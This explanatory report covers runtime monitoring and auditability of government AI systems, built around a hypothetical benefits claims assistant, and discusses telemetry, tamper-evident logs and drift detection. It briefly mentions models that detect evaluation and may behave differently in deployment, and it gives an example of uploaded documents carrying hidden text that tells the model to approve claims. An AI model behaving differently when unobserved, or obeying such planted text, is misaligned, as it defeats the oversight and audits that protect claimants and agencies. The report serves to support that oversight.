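# Monitoring Government AI Systems While They Run: Instrumentation, Audit Rights and Visibility

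## What is runtime monitoring, and why are tests before launch not enough?

Runtime monitoring is the measurement of an AI system's behaviour during real use, either continuously or at intervals. It covers the requests people actually send, whereas tests before launch use cases chosen in advance. Monitoring is awkward for government agencies because vendors build, host and update many of the AI systems they use, but the agencies still answer for the results. US federal policy already has continuous-monitoring requirements for agencies.

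Monitoring is a loose term. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses it for any measurement of a system that is at least partly in operation, from tracking to plain data collection. The paper excludes studies of the wider economy or of how many people adopt AI.

A hypothetical benefits agency uses a claims assistant that handles 10,000 requests a day. A claimant sends in a form with supporting documents. The assistant reads them, looks up the claimant's record in the agency's database and recommends either "approve" or "refer to an officer". A wrong "approve" leads the agency to pay money the claimant is not owed, and a wrong "refer" delays payment to someone who is entitled to it.

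An integrator, the firm that assembles the product, built the assistant for the agency. It wrote the assistant's instructions, connected it to the database and runs the service. A model developer supplies the language model, which runs on a cloud host's machines. The claimant may never learn that a model was involved in the decision. Each party sees a different part of what happens to a claim.

Measuring the assistant requires instrumentation, which is the code and interfaces built into a system to record what it does. The data they send out is called telemetry. OpenTelemetry's *Observability primer*, the introductory guide to a widely used set of instrumentation tools, divides telemetry into logs, metrics and traces. A log is a timestamped message about an event. A metric is a number aggregated over a period, such as the error rate for the past hour. A trace follows one request through every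 service it touches, and each step along the way is called a span. The trace of a benefits claim might have one span each for the arrival of the form, the database lookup, the call to the model and the recommendation.

Knowing that a service is running is not enough, as the same guide illustrates with a web shop. The shop can be up 100% of the time and still be unreliable if customers who click on black shoes do not always find black shoes in their basket. Likewise, a claims assistant could answer within two seconds and look healthy on an uptime chart while sending every valid disability claim to the back of the officers' queue.

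### Monitoring and audit

An agency monitors a system to learn whether it is working now, while auditors establish what it did and who is accountable for it. Monitoring and auditing use some of the same data but have different requirements for it.

If the share of claims that the assistant refers jumps from 20% to 35%, an hourly count will show it. But if a claimant whose case sat in the queue for four months takes the agency to a tribunal a year later, someone must establish which version of the model read the claim, what instructions it had, what the database returned and who approved that setup. An hourly count doesn't record any of this. The tribunal needs auditability, which means that someone other than the operator can later establish what a system did and why, from records they can obtain.

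*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes ordinary logs from audit records by who reads them and why. Developers read logs to find bugs, while auditors and regulators read audit records to reconstruct what a system did and under whose authority, perhaps long afterwards and with only partial access. The paper criticises the common habit of labelling ordinary logs "compliance" and treating them as an audit trail. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which analyses much larger risks, makes a similar distinction between monitoring, which reveals changes and failures, and auditing, which allows decisions to be reconstructed and independently examined.

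Practitioners have not settled on this division, though. A participant at one of NIST's workshops asked, "What is the difference between monitoring and an audit?" Rao and colleagues also list the relationship between the two as an open question.

### Why a passed test does not settle later behaviour

An agency that tests the claims assistant on 500 past claims and finds no errors still can't rule out a small error rate. If the true error rate were *p*, the chance of 500 correct answers in a row would be (1 − *p*)^500, which stays above 5% until *p* reaches about 0.6%. At 10,000 requests a day, an error rate of 0.6% means 60 wrong recommendations. Small residual error rates are also quite normal. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) measured how often large language models (LLMs) make things up when they answer questions about documents, and the best model under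 the best conditions still fabricated 1.19% of its answers. At that rate, the claims assistant would produce 119 fabrications a day. Nobody can say whether reading benefit claims is harder or easier than the study's task without measuring it.

Even the calculation about 500 claims overstates what the test can show. It holds only if the assistant treats the same claim the same way each time, live claims resemble the test claims, and nobody alters the assistant after launch.

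**The same input can produce different outputs.** A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or parts of words. It assigns a probability to each possible next token, then picks one. The "temperature" setting controls how much chance affects the pick. Outputs often vary even at temperature zero, where the model should always pick the most likely token and so repeat itself exactly. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports the results of rerunning identical prompts at temperature zero on two small, older models. gpt-4o-mini gave distinct outputs in about 24% of runs and llama3.1-8b in about 9%. Much of this variation may be harmless rewording, since the outputs stayed very similar in vocabulary. But the substance of answers can also change. *PromptResponse* (2026) describes an experiment in which Atil and colleagues ran five models on eight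 tasks at settings meant to be deterministic, and accuracy varied by up to 15% between runs.

*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) compares token probabilities across several models and types of processor. Run-to-run differences were negligible when the model was almost certain and significant when a token's probability was between 0.2 and 0.8. If the same is true of the claims assistant, a clear-cut claim should get the same result every time, but a borderline one could get "approve" on one run and "refer" on the next. A test set made up mostly of clear-cut claims would miss these differences.

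In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured how much inconsistency a single-try score hides. They wrote 544 questions that people find easy, in groups of four close variants, and ran 18 models on each question six times. Their strict measure is the probability that four runs drawn at random from the six are all correct. A question that a model gets right five times out of six scores 83% on the single-try measure but only 33% on the strict one (5 of the 15 possible draws). A group's score is the product of its four questions' strict scores. The five best models scored 96% to 98% on single tries and averaged 85.8% on the group measure. These figures overstate how often models fail in ordinary work, because the researchers kept only questions that some model had already got wrong. Still, a vendor can truthfully report 97% accuracy for a system that answers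 the same simple problem inconsistently.

**Real inputs differ from test inputs.** In the same experiment, among the twelve best models, between 61% and 85% of the groups with any failure had failures on only one of the four variants, and the model answered the other three correctly on all six runs. Passing a test on one wording is therefore rather weak evidence that a model will pass on another, and 10,000 claimants a day will use many different wordings. They will also send photographs of payslips. Kelly and colleagues found that the nine best models scored 83% to 97% on the group measure for text alone and 64% to 89% where a question included an image.

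Tests can also leave out most of the system. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) notes that a model usually runs in a pipeline with data sources, other models and later decision steps, so testing the model alone reveals little about the pipeline. Rao and colleagues add that some models have detected that they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently in use than in tests.

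Some inputs also come from people who are trying to break the system. According to NIST's summary, *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2026) proves mathematically that a fixed set of guardrails is not universally robust against attackers who adapt their prompts. NIST, where Vassilev works, takes the proof as support for replacing "one and done" security with continuous monitoring and updating. The proof concerns deliberate attacks, so it does not show that a fixed system must fail with honest users.

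**Vendors change the system after the test.** *PromptResponse* recounts the best-known measurement of this, from 2023, in which Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, to tell prime numbers from composite ones. Its accuracy fell from 84% to 51% between March and June. That does not necessarily mean it became worse at tasks such as reading benefit claims, but it shows that a model under the same name can behave very differently three months later.

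Replacement can be more abrupt. While Kelly and colleagues at Google were preparing their benchmark, the company retired Gemini 3.5 Flash, one of the models they had used to write the questions, and routed requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash, so they had to leave the old model out of their results. An agency in the same position would still get answers, perhaps better ones, but its test results would be for a model it was no longer using.

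Other parts of the system can change besides the model. The integrator also controls the system instructions, the standing text sent to the model with every request. Adding one sentence that tells the claims assistant to refer any claim with a hard-to-read document could shift thousands of claims into the officers' queue. Changes to connected tools can also alter results, even when the model and its instructions stay the same. If a database team renames the field for household income, the assistant may find nothing there and treat the claimant as having no income. Carnegie Mellon University's *Exploring AI Incident Documentation Practice* (2026), a presentation at a NIST workshop, lists data updates and model retraining among the times when things go wrong. Participants in the earlier NIST workshops complained about the pace of vendor releases and about having to check that new features fit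 policy before they go live.

Tests before launch are still worth running because they stop bad systems early and supply a baseline, the measured performance against which an agency compares later behaviour. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) treats runtime monitoring as a necessary layer of validation that cannot replace the evidence gathered earlier. That seems right, because an agency can learn little from a referral rate of 35% if it never established what the rate should be.

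### What NIST found about the state of the practice

In NIST AI 800-4, published in March 2026, Rao and colleagues set out to learn what practitioners monitor and what gets in their way. The report draws on 87 papers and three online workshops held in April and May 2025. One workshop was for federal staff (33 attended), another for invited outside specialists (26), and the third for NIST's AI Consortium (157). These figures add up to 216, although the report gives a total of over 250. It credits about 200 outside experts and staff of more than ten federal agencies. Two reviewers sorted the participants' statements by theme, working from notes because nobody recorded the sessions.

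The sorting produced six categories of monitoring. The examples in the table apply them to the invented claims assistant and are not NIST's.

| Category | What it covers | Example at the benefits agency |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | The share of recommendations that a senior officer overturns on rechecking a random sample |
| Operational | Whether the infrastructure gives consistent service | Response times and outages on the days when most claims arrive |
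| Human factors | How people and the system work together, and whether it is transparent to them | Whether officers still disagree with the assistant sometimes, or have begun to wave its advice through |
| Security | Where the system is open to attack and misuse | Uploaded documents with hidden text that tells the model to approve the claim |
| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws, standards and directives | Whether the service deletes claimants' documents by the legal deadline |
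| Large-scale impacts | Wide downstream effects on people | Whether claimants in some regions wait longer for their money than before the launch |

Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap. If an officer accepts bad advice without checking it, that is a human-factors problem that soon becomes a functionality problem too. Human factors made up a larger share of what practitioners said in the workshops than of what researchers had written in the papers, while security made up a larger share of the papers. Rao and colleagues suggest that human factors may be relatively underexplored, although a count of remarks is weak evidence for that.

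Their main finding is that best practices, validated methods and common terminology for monitoring are still "nascent". Participants agreed that monitoring was necessary but could not point to trusted standards for doing it. "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how," said one. Another wondered, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" Others asked who should do the monitoring and whether anyone had set performance baselines. The ground truth, meaning the correct answers to compare outputs with, is often late, expensive or missing. At the benefits agency, nobody would learn that an approved claim was wrong unless someone went back and checked it.

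The report is good evidence of what troubles practitioners, but not of how common those troubles are, because it doesn't count the agencies that monitor or give failure rates. Two of the workshops were by invitation, and more than half of the participants at the largest workshop described themselves as academic researchers. The literature review stops at June 2025, so it misses more than a year of work on a fast-moving subject.

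Later US documents have filled little of the gap. They can also be confusing to search for, because an executive order of September 2026 told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" (SI) instead of AI, as Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents, including monitoring. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. It offers a body like the benefits agency at most a statement that the practices "may also apply" to those who deploy such agents. A NIST bulletin of 2 November, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), still lists monitoring, evidence collection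 and the division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as future work.

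## What must a system record for its behaviour to be checked?

A system must record enough for an outsider to reconstruct a single decision long afterwards: what went in, which model and instructions handled it, what came out and what people did next. Suppose a claim for housing support reaches the hypothetical benefits agency at 10:42 on 3 March. The claims assistant recommends "approve", an officer agrees that afternoon, and the agency starts to pay. In September, a routine check finds that the household earned too much to qualify. The claimant may have hidden income, the model may have misread the payslip, the database may have returned a wrong figure, or the officer may have missed something. The answer matters greatly to the claimant, because the agency now wants its money back.

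The trace of this claim might look as follows. Each line is a span, and the indented spans are steps within the top one.

```
claim received                               1,900 ms
    read the payslip                           400 ms
    search the benefit rules                   100 ms
    model call: asks for household income      500 ms
    income lookup in the agency's database     100 ms
    model call: recommends "approve"           700 ms
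    output filter                               50 ms
```

Every step finished without an error, but the database team had renamed the household income field the night before. The lookup therefore came back empty, and the model counted only the pay on the claimant's own payslip.

A metric, such as the hourly approval rate, might rise a little that day, but nobody could identify the claim or the cause from it. The database's log might contain the line "lookup completed, 0 rows", which helps only if someone can tell which claim it belongs to. The span links that line to the claim. It has a start time, an end time, its own identifier, the identifier of the span above it and a set of named fields, which OpenTelemetry calls attributes.

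### The fields and the questions they answer

| What to record | For this claim | Question that stays open without it |
|---|---|---|
| User and time | Case number, officer's account, 10:42 on 3 March | Whose claim was this, and what did the database contain at that moment? |
| Model version and settings | Exact name of the model that answered, temperature, output limit | Was this the model that the agency tested? |
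| System instructions | Version 14 of the integrator's text | Had the integrator changed the assistant's task? |
| Retrieved documents | Two paragraphs of the housing rules, with their dates | Did the assistant have the right rule to work from? |
| Tool calls and permissions | Income lookup, empty result, read-only access | What did the database return, and who had allowed the lookup? |
| Output | "Approve", with a two-sentence explanation | What did the officer read? |
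| Filter decisions | Passed, nothing removed | Did the model omit something, or did a filter take it out? |
| Officer's final decision | Accepted after nine seconds | Did a person check the recommendation? |
| Outcome | Overpayment found on 14 September | Was the recommendation right? |

Many of these fields have standard names. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* list the attributes for generative model calls, document searches and tool calls. Shared names matter because different companies write different parts of a system's code. OpenTelemetry (2026) explains that a web request should look the same whichever library or language produced it, so that users can build queries and dashboards on one common description.

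OpenTelemetry's conventions have one attribute for the model name that the caller requested and another for the name of the model that produced the response. The two can differ when a vendor retires a model and reroutes its traffic, as Google did with Gemini 3.5 Flash. A record of the requested name alone would not show the change. But OpenTelemetry recommends the second attribute without requiring it, and the recording code can usually only copy the name that the vendor returns. The recorded provider name is even less reliable, because many hosts accept requests in OpenAI's format and the code may record OpenAI as the provider of a model that another company built or runs.

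The settings take little storage and are sometimes enough to explain a problem. For example, if the attribute for why the model stopped contains "length", the model hit its output limit, and the officer may have read an explanation that was cut off.

System instructions are the same for thousands of claims in a row. If they take up 8 KB, storing them with every request adds 80 MB a day of repeated text. The integrator can instead store each version once and put only the version number in the trace.

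The trace also needs the date or version of each retrieved document. OpenTelemetry's minimum for each document is an identifier and a relevance score. If the agency amends the housing rules in June and keeps the same identifier, someone who uses it in September to check a March decision will read the amended rules instead of the ones the system retrieved.

This claim went wrong at the lookup, and the standard fields could easily fail to show it. The conventions call for an error attribute only if the operation ended in an error, and an empty result is not an error. The attribute that records what a tool returned is optional, so with the default settings the trace would show a successful 100-millisecond lookup and no sign of the cause.

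OpenTelemetry's April 2026 list of fields for tool calls has none for permissions either, but some vendors add their own. Anthropic's *Configure a custom OpenTelemetry collector* explains how to set this up for a Microsoft Office add-in that runs on its Claude models. The add-in labels each tool call as a read or a write and records whether the user approved that action, had given standing approval or left it in a queue for review. An agency could use this to separate changes that a person approved one by one from changes that went through automatically. It would learn less about tools from outside suppliers, because the add-in records them all under the same generic name.

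The same add-in leaves the assistant's replies out of its traces, so Anthropic's description of the traces as a "complete, ordered transcript" is an overstatement. A reviewer could see what the user asked and what the tools did, but not what the user read in reply. At least one police report-writing tool had a similar gap because it kept no first draft.

The log also needs a separate entry for each filter decision. Suppose an output filter strips medical details from the model's explanations, and an officer then rejects a disability claim for lack of medical grounds. If the log doesn't show the filter's decision, the omission looks like the model's mistake. The April 2026 list of attributes for model calls has none for filter decisions, so the integrator would have to add one.

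The officer's decision and the eventual outcome usually sit in the agency's own case system, outside any vendor's trace. The agency can connect them to the trace if it saves the trace identifier with the case in March. Workshop participants told Rao and colleagues that some performance measurements need this kind of long-term tracking and correlation. But if the integrator deletes traces after 90 days, the March trace will be gone by the time the overpayment is found in September. When setting a retention period, the agency therefore has to consider how long its outcomes take to arrive as well as the legal minimum for keeping records.

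Some vendors also supply the reasoning a model writes before it answers. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that this reasoning is an incomplete guide to how the model reached its answer.

### Linking the steps across companies

The integrator's application receives the claim, the agency's database answers the lookup, and a cloud host runs the model, so the spans are first recorded on at least three organisations' computers. A shared identifier lets someone link them.

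When the form arrives, the integrator's application generates a random 16-byte trace identifier. It attaches this to every request it sends onward, along with the identifier of the span that made the request. The receiving system, if it supports the scheme, labels its own spans with the same trace identifier and records the caller's span as their parent. The usual format for passing these values is W3C Trace Context, a web standard. Each company can keep its own spans and hand over those with a given trace identifier when the agency asks, so the companies do not have to pool their logs in advance.

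Model developers have begun to support this kind of tracing. Anthropic passes the trace context into its coding agent, Claude Code, so the agent's steps can join a trace that the customer's application has already started. *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October the company opened a public beta that exports traces from its developer platform to customers' existing monitoring tools. The vendor still decides what goes into those traces.

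Records can be hard to link even in ordinary use. In the Office add-in, each uploaded file gets its own trace, and Anthropic tells administrators to match it to the user's request by session and time. If an officer uploads payslips for two claims within the same minute, that method may not separate them. Customers who reach the model through a cloud host such as Amazon Bedrock get no file-upload spans or user identity. To find out who made a request, they have to compare session identifiers with their own sign-in records.

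A faulty or malicious plug-in could also attach another claim's identifier to its own requests, which would put its steps in the wrong claimant's history. For this reason, the open-source agent OpenClaw removes or replaces identifiers that callers supply. The agency might reasonably do the same by generating each identifier itself and not accepting any from outside.

Participants in NIST's workshops named logging across distributed infrastructure as a barrier to monitoring. Rao and colleagues note that when many agents run on different machines, communication delays make it impossible to record all their states at the same instant. The parent links within a trace show which step each span belongs to, but not the order of spans that share a parent. All six steps of the 3 March claim sit directly under "claim received", so the agency has to order them by their timestamps. When different companies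 recorded the steps, that order is reliable only to the extent that their clocks agree.

### What the default settings leave out

By default, instrumentation that follows OpenTelemetry's conventions records model names, token counts, timings and errors, but not message text. That may be enough to find out why an agent took 45 seconds to answer a simple question, the opening example in OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call*, but not whether the answer was right.

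This default is sensible because instructions, user messages and model outputs are often large and sensitive, and engineers who monitor response times don't need to read about a claimant's illness. Developers can opt in to recording this text in two ways. They can put it in the spans, which OpenTelemetry considers best suited to settings such as testing before launch, where volumes are manageable and privacy rules are not an obstacle. For live systems with sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the text elsewhere, under separate access controls, and putting only a reference in the span. A benefits agency should clearly take the second approach. But the April text lists a common format for those references as still to be written, so two vendors may implement them differently.

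Defaults also differ between products, even those from the same company. Anthropic's Claude Desktop leaves prompts, responses and tool inputs out of its telemetry unless an administrator turns them on, but the company's Office add-in sends prompts and tool data to the customer's telemetry collector as soon as one is set up. OpenClaw's setting for capturing content excludes the system prompt, so an agency could turn on every available option and still have no copy of the system's instructions.

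Text that does get through may be incomplete. The Office add-in cuts prompts, tool inputs and tool outputs at 4,000 characters each. A claimant's letter of 1,500 words runs to about 9,000 characters, so the trace would lose more than half of it. The add-in marks the cut and records the prompt's original length, so a reviewer can see how much is missing. Administrators can raise the limit to 32,000 characters, but Anthropic warns that some storage systems drop a span if a field is too long, so that it is "lost from the audit trail entirely".

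The conventions are also still changing. According to Greptime (2026), a database company, each of the five releases from version 1.37 to 1.41 changed the generative AI conventions. In June 2026 the project moved them to a separate repository so that they could develop at their own pace. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that this repository had no official release by 21 August. The conventions' status was still "Development", which means that names and definitions can change. In October, *Day 29｜展望* (Fngi, 2026), part of a practitioner's series on monitoring AI agents, still described them as unstable.

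An agency can lose data from its dashboards when an attribute is renamed. Version 1.37 of the OpenTelemetry conventions replaced `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`. A dashboard that filters on the old name will show fewer requests after an update and report no error. Fngi recommends treating attribute names as a versioned contract, converting them to one form before storage and regularly checking that dashboards still cover the expected data. Under OpenTelemetry's transition rule, existing instrumentation should keep the old names unless the user opts in to the new ones. This avoids sudden breaks, but it also means that two up-to-date products can label the same thing differently.

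An agency that asks for "OpenTelemetry support" in a contract therefore specifies rather little. It would do better to name a version and list the optional fields it wants.

### Volume, cost and sampling

Suppose the trace of one claim takes up 50 KB, roughly the size of 8,000 words of plain text. At 10,000 claims a day, that comes to 500 MB a day, or about 180 GB a year. At an assumed price of two cents per gigabyte a month, the agency could store a full year of traces for less than $4 a month. Searchable monitoring services charge more than plain storage, but this is a small volume of data for a large organisation.

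Storing one 2 MB photograph of a payslip per claim would add 20 GB a day to the trace, or 7.3 TB a year. But the agency already has to keep these photographs in the claimants' files, so the trace needs only a reference to the exact file that the model read.

Staff time is probably the larger expense. To instrument a framework for generative AI, engineers have to find where in its code to add the instrumentation, map the framework's operations to the standard attributes, test the result and repair it whenever the framework changes. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) reports that this takes substantial engineering time for each new framework. The project is testing whether a team of AI agents can do much of this work, with engineers reviewing the plan and the code. Workshop participants told Rao and colleagues that some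 organisations may avoid monitoring because of its cost. They also complained that practitioners make too little use of the telemetry they already have.

A common way to save money is sampling, which means keeping only some of the traces. OpenClaw, for instance, has a setting that runs from 0.0 (keeps no traces) to 1.0 (keeps all of them). Sampling works well for estimating rates. If the agency keeps a random tenth of its traces, or 1,000 a day, it can estimate a referral rate of 20% to within about 2.5 percentage points (at 95% confidence), and it would easily notice a jump to 35%. But a tribunal can't decide a case from an estimated rate, and there is a 90% chance that the agency didn't keep the trace of the 3 March claim.

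More selective sampling does not fully solve this. A system that chooses which traces to keep at the start of a request can use only the information available then, such as the requested model and the type of operation, so it can't favour requests that later go wrong. A system that waits until the end can keep every trace with an error, but that rule would not have selected the 3 March claim, which had no errors. Independent sampling by several companies loses even more. If the integrator and the cloud host each kept a random tenth of their traces, both halves of the record would survive for only 1% of claims. They can avoid this by passing the sampling decision along with the trace identifier.

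The agency should keep every trace for decisions about people's money. The traces take up 180 GB a year, so sampling them would save very little. The agency could still sample the bulkier performance data that engineers use for debugging.

### Agents that run for hours

Everything gets harder when the system is an agent that works through a long task by itself. Imagine one that spends a night clearing a backlog of old claims in 500 steps, each of which adds 2 KB of text to its working history. Such an agent normally sends the whole history to the model at every step. OpenTelemetry's attribute for input messages contains the chat history that the model received, so a literal recording stores the early text hundreds of times. The total is

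2 KB × (1 + 2 + … + 500) = 250,500 KB,

or about 250 MB, for a run that produced only 1 MB of new text. Storing each piece once and referring back to it avoids nearly all of this.

An agent may also hand parts of the job to subagents. Claude Code places a subagent's model and tool calls under the span that started it, so the whole chain of delegation appears as one trace. A session identifier connects separate requests. Both features help show which instruction led to which action, but Anthropic labels tracing as beta and says names may change between releases.

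A model can process only a limited amount of text at once. When a conversation nears that limit, the Office add-in replaces it with a summary and continues. The trace records the number of tokens before and after the summary and whether the step succeeded, but Anthropic lists no field for the summary itself. If a claims agent's summary left out the sentence "the partner moved out in January", a reviewer would see that the agent had summarised the conversation and that its later decisions ignored the partner's move, but would not have the text connecting the two.

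Crashes cause another gap in the record. Tracing software normally sends a span, the record of one step, when that step ends, so if the agent crashes, the spans for unfinished steps may never be sent. An agency that wants to know what an agent was doing when it failed needs a log entry written at the start of each action as well as at the end.

### Making later changes detectable

In September, both the integrator and the database team have reason to want the record of 3 March to look different. A tamper-evident log lets others detect changes to it, though it does not prevent them.

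Such logs rely on hash functions, which turn data of any length into a short value of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, produces 32 bytes. Changing a single character of the input completely changes the output, and nobody has published a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash.

In a hash chain, each entry's hash depends on the one before. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling AI agents from outside the machine they run on, calculates it from the previous hash, a sequence number and the content of the entry:

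*h*ᵢ = SHA-256(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *i*, *content*ᵢ)

Suppose entry 5,000 records an empty income lookup and someone changes it to "£2,100". A checker who recalculates the entry's hash gets a different value from the stored one. The culprit can replace the stored hash too, but entry 5,001's hash was calculated partly from the old one, so the mismatch moves there. To hide the change, the culprit must recalculate the hash of every later entry.

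But an administrator with full access could do that for a year's entries in minutes. *aiAuthZ* acknowledges that a complete rewrite can be detected only by comparing the chain with a copy of its latest hash that the administrator couldn't alter, so the design lets operators deposit that hash in outside storage. How often they do so matters, because an integrator that deposits a hash every midnight can still rewrite an entry made at 10:42 undetected until the end of that day.

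A chain is also clumsy for proving one entry to an outsider. To get from the 3 March entry to the hash at the end of the year, the claimant's lawyer would need data from about 3 million later entries. A Merkle tree reduces this enormously. It works like this for eight entries:

1. Hash each entry to get *h*₁ to *h*₈.
2. Hash neighbouring pairs together, which gives *h*₁₂, *h*₃₄, *h*₅₆ and *h*₇₈.
3. Hash those in pairs to get *h*₁₂₃₄ and *h*₅₆₇₈.
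4. Hash the last two together to get the root, and deposit the root with an outside party.

To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the operator hands over the entry and three hashes: *h*₄, *h*₁₂ and *h*₅₆₇₈. The lawyer hashes entry 3 and combines the result with *h*₄ to get *h*₃₄. Combining that with *h*₁₂ gives *h*₁₂₃₄, and combining that with *h*₅₆₇₈ gives the root. If this root matches the deposited one, the entry was in the log when the operator deposited the root, and nobody has changed the entry since.

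Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. A year's traces make 3.65 million entries, which lies between 2²¹ (about 2.1 million) and 2²² (about 4.2 million), so a proof needs about 22 hashes. At 32 bytes each, that is 704 bytes.

Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, already uses this method for billions of certificates. *Right to History* (2026), which applies the method to the actions of AI agents, cites a result by Crosby and Wallach that a log of 80 million events needs only 3 KB of proof. These systems also use consistency proofs, which show that today's log contains every entry from yesterday's in the same order. Without them, an operator could show one version of the log to the agency and another to the tribunal.

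The proof for one claimant includes the hash of a neighbouring entry, which may concern someone else. If that entry is short and predictable, such as a case number followed by "approve" or "refer", an outsider could hash all the likely versions and see which one matches. Adding a long random value to each entry before hashing prevents this.

Records can be tamper-evident even when the operator has a duty to delete personal data. In *aiAuthZ*, the chain covers a hash of each entry's content rather than the content itself, so the operator can erase a claimant's text once the retention period ends and the chain still verifies. The remaining record provides evidence that a decision took place and what its result was, and the erasure is added as a new entry.

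### Events that never reached the log

Neither a hash chain nor a Merkle tree can prove that the log is complete. Suppose that on 3 March the assistant opened both the claimant's record and a neighbour's, but the integrator's software logged only the first. The log would have the same entries, hashes and root as if the assistant had opened only the claimant's record, so no test of the log could detect the omission.

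*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) formalises this argument. One authenticated entry can be enough to prove that an agent broke the rules, given a complete list of what it was permitted to do. But supporting the claim that it never broke them requires independent records in which any violation would have appeared.

The paper also cites an experiment from another preprint, in which researchers planted 28 omissions and fabrications in the log kept by an agent's own software. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the software flagged all 28. Because the researchers planted the faults, the result does not show how often real logs are incomplete. The hash chain's failure is as expected from the argument, though, because the chain protects whatever record it receives, even a false or incomplete one.

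*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a tamper-evident recorder for agents, lists completeness as a "non-goal" and guarantees only the events that reach it. It also mentions a draft audit format for agents from the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, which uses a hash chain but comes with no evaluation. A vendor's "immutable audit trail" may well protect recorded events from being changed without giving any assurance that every event was recorded.

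Most omissions are probably accidental. OpenTelemetry's *When Missing Telemetry Is the Signal* (2026) describes a workflow in which every service stays available while one transfer between them silently drops events. Error rates stay low, and an empty dashboard could mean either that nothing happened or that the reporting stopped.

The agency can look for gaps by comparing records that different systems make for different purposes. If its case system received 10,000 claims on 3 March and the integrator supplied 9,940 traces, 60 are missing. The database can keep its own list of lookups, which would reveal the lookup of the neighbour's record. The agency can also route all requests to the model through a gateway that it controls and count them there. These comparisons don't help if the same faulty code produces every record, so they are most useful when separate organisations run the systems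 being compared.

An entry can have a valid hash and still be false. If the integrator's software had turned the empty lookup into "household income: £0" before writing the entry, the log would have preserved the wrong figure. It would also preserve a model name that the vendor reported incorrectly. The agency would need the database's record to find the income error, and it may have no independent source for the model's name.

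### Who should hold the log and its keys

If the integrator runs both the assistant and the log, the agency still has to trust the integrator. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) says that logs an organisation operates within its own "trust domain" may provide evidence of tampering, but others must still trust the operator. The paper proposes depositing hashes on a blockchain, but accepts that public append-only logs or trusted timestamps, which an outside service signs, may offer similar properties under different trust assumptions. An agency that already has a court, an auditor or an archive willing to hold a hash probably does not need a blockchain.

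Moving the log to the agency solves only part of the problem, because the agency is not neutral either. In the housing case, the agency is demanding money, and its database team caused the mistake. A log that only the agency controls would give the claimant little more protection than one that only the integrator controls.

The keys need similar care, because anyone who holds the signing key can sign a false entry that looks genuine, and anyone who holds the decryption key can read every claimant's file. In *aiAuthZ*, the machine that runs the agent holds no keys, so an agent that goes wrong, or an intruder who takes over that machine, cannot sign log entries.

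In a reasonable arrangement for the benefits agency, the integrator's software could add log entries but not change or delete them. The agency would store the log and hold the decryption keys. It would back up the keys, because the text can't be read without them, and restrict who can use them, because a year of claims in one place is an obvious target for attackers. Each night it would send the latest root to an outside body such as the national audit office. A year of roots takes up less than 12 KB and contains nothing about any claimant.

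## How can an operator tell that a system has stopped working as intended?

An operator can tell by comparing the system's recent behaviour with its baseline and working out whether the difference is too large to be chance and large enough to matter. Records supply the data for this but don't raise an alarm by themselves. At the hypothetical benefits agency, getting from the records to an alarm might take five steps:

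1. Choose a measure. The agency picks the share of the claims assistant's recommendations that are wrong.
2. Set a baseline. Officers recheck a random sample of claims in the first months and find that 2% of recommendations are wrong.
3. Set a threshold. The agency decides that it will tolerate a rate of up to 3%.
4. Test. Officers recheck new random samples, and an analyst works out whether the rate has passed the threshold.
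5. Investigate. If it has, someone reads the traces of the wrong recommendations to find the cause.

Dolin, Li and colleagues argue in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) that hospitals should make the fourth step a formal hypothesis test with a known rate of false alarms. Their test raises an alarm only if there is good evidence that performance has dropped by more than a tolerance, τ, which the operator sets in advance. Without a tolerance, a large agency would get alarms about trivial changes. At 300,000 claims a month, even a rise in the referral rate from 20.0% to 20.3% is statistically significant. The value of τ can't be derived statistically, because it depends on how many wrong decisions the agency is prepared to accept.

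Dolin and colleagues leave out generative models, such as the one in the claims assistant. Their performance test should still work for the assistant's recommendations, since it requires only a list of right and wrong results. The test is harder to apply to the assistant's written explanations, which have no single correct version.

The baseline also has to allow for normal variation. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment*, a review of hospital AI, describes a COVID-19 model with an AUROC of about 0.70 over its first 19 weeks of use. AUROC is the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The model's AUROC varied between 0.66 and 0.74, so an alarm set at 0.68 could have gone off even though the model was performing about as well as usual.

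### Inputs, outputs and accuracy can change separately

The agency cares about accuracy, but measuring it requires ground truth. Inputs and outputs are available immediately, so most automatic monitoring looks for drift in those. But accuracy, inputs and outputs can each change while the other two stay the same.

| What changes | How it could happen at the benefits agency while the other two stay the same |
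|---|---|
| Inputs | Claimants start to send photographs instead of scans, and the assistant reads both equally well |
| Outputs | A new model version makes fewer wrong approvals and equally many more wrong referrals, so it approves fewer claims but its total error rate is still 2% |
| Accuracy | Parliament lowers the income limit, and the assistant keeps applying the old one to the same kinds of claims |

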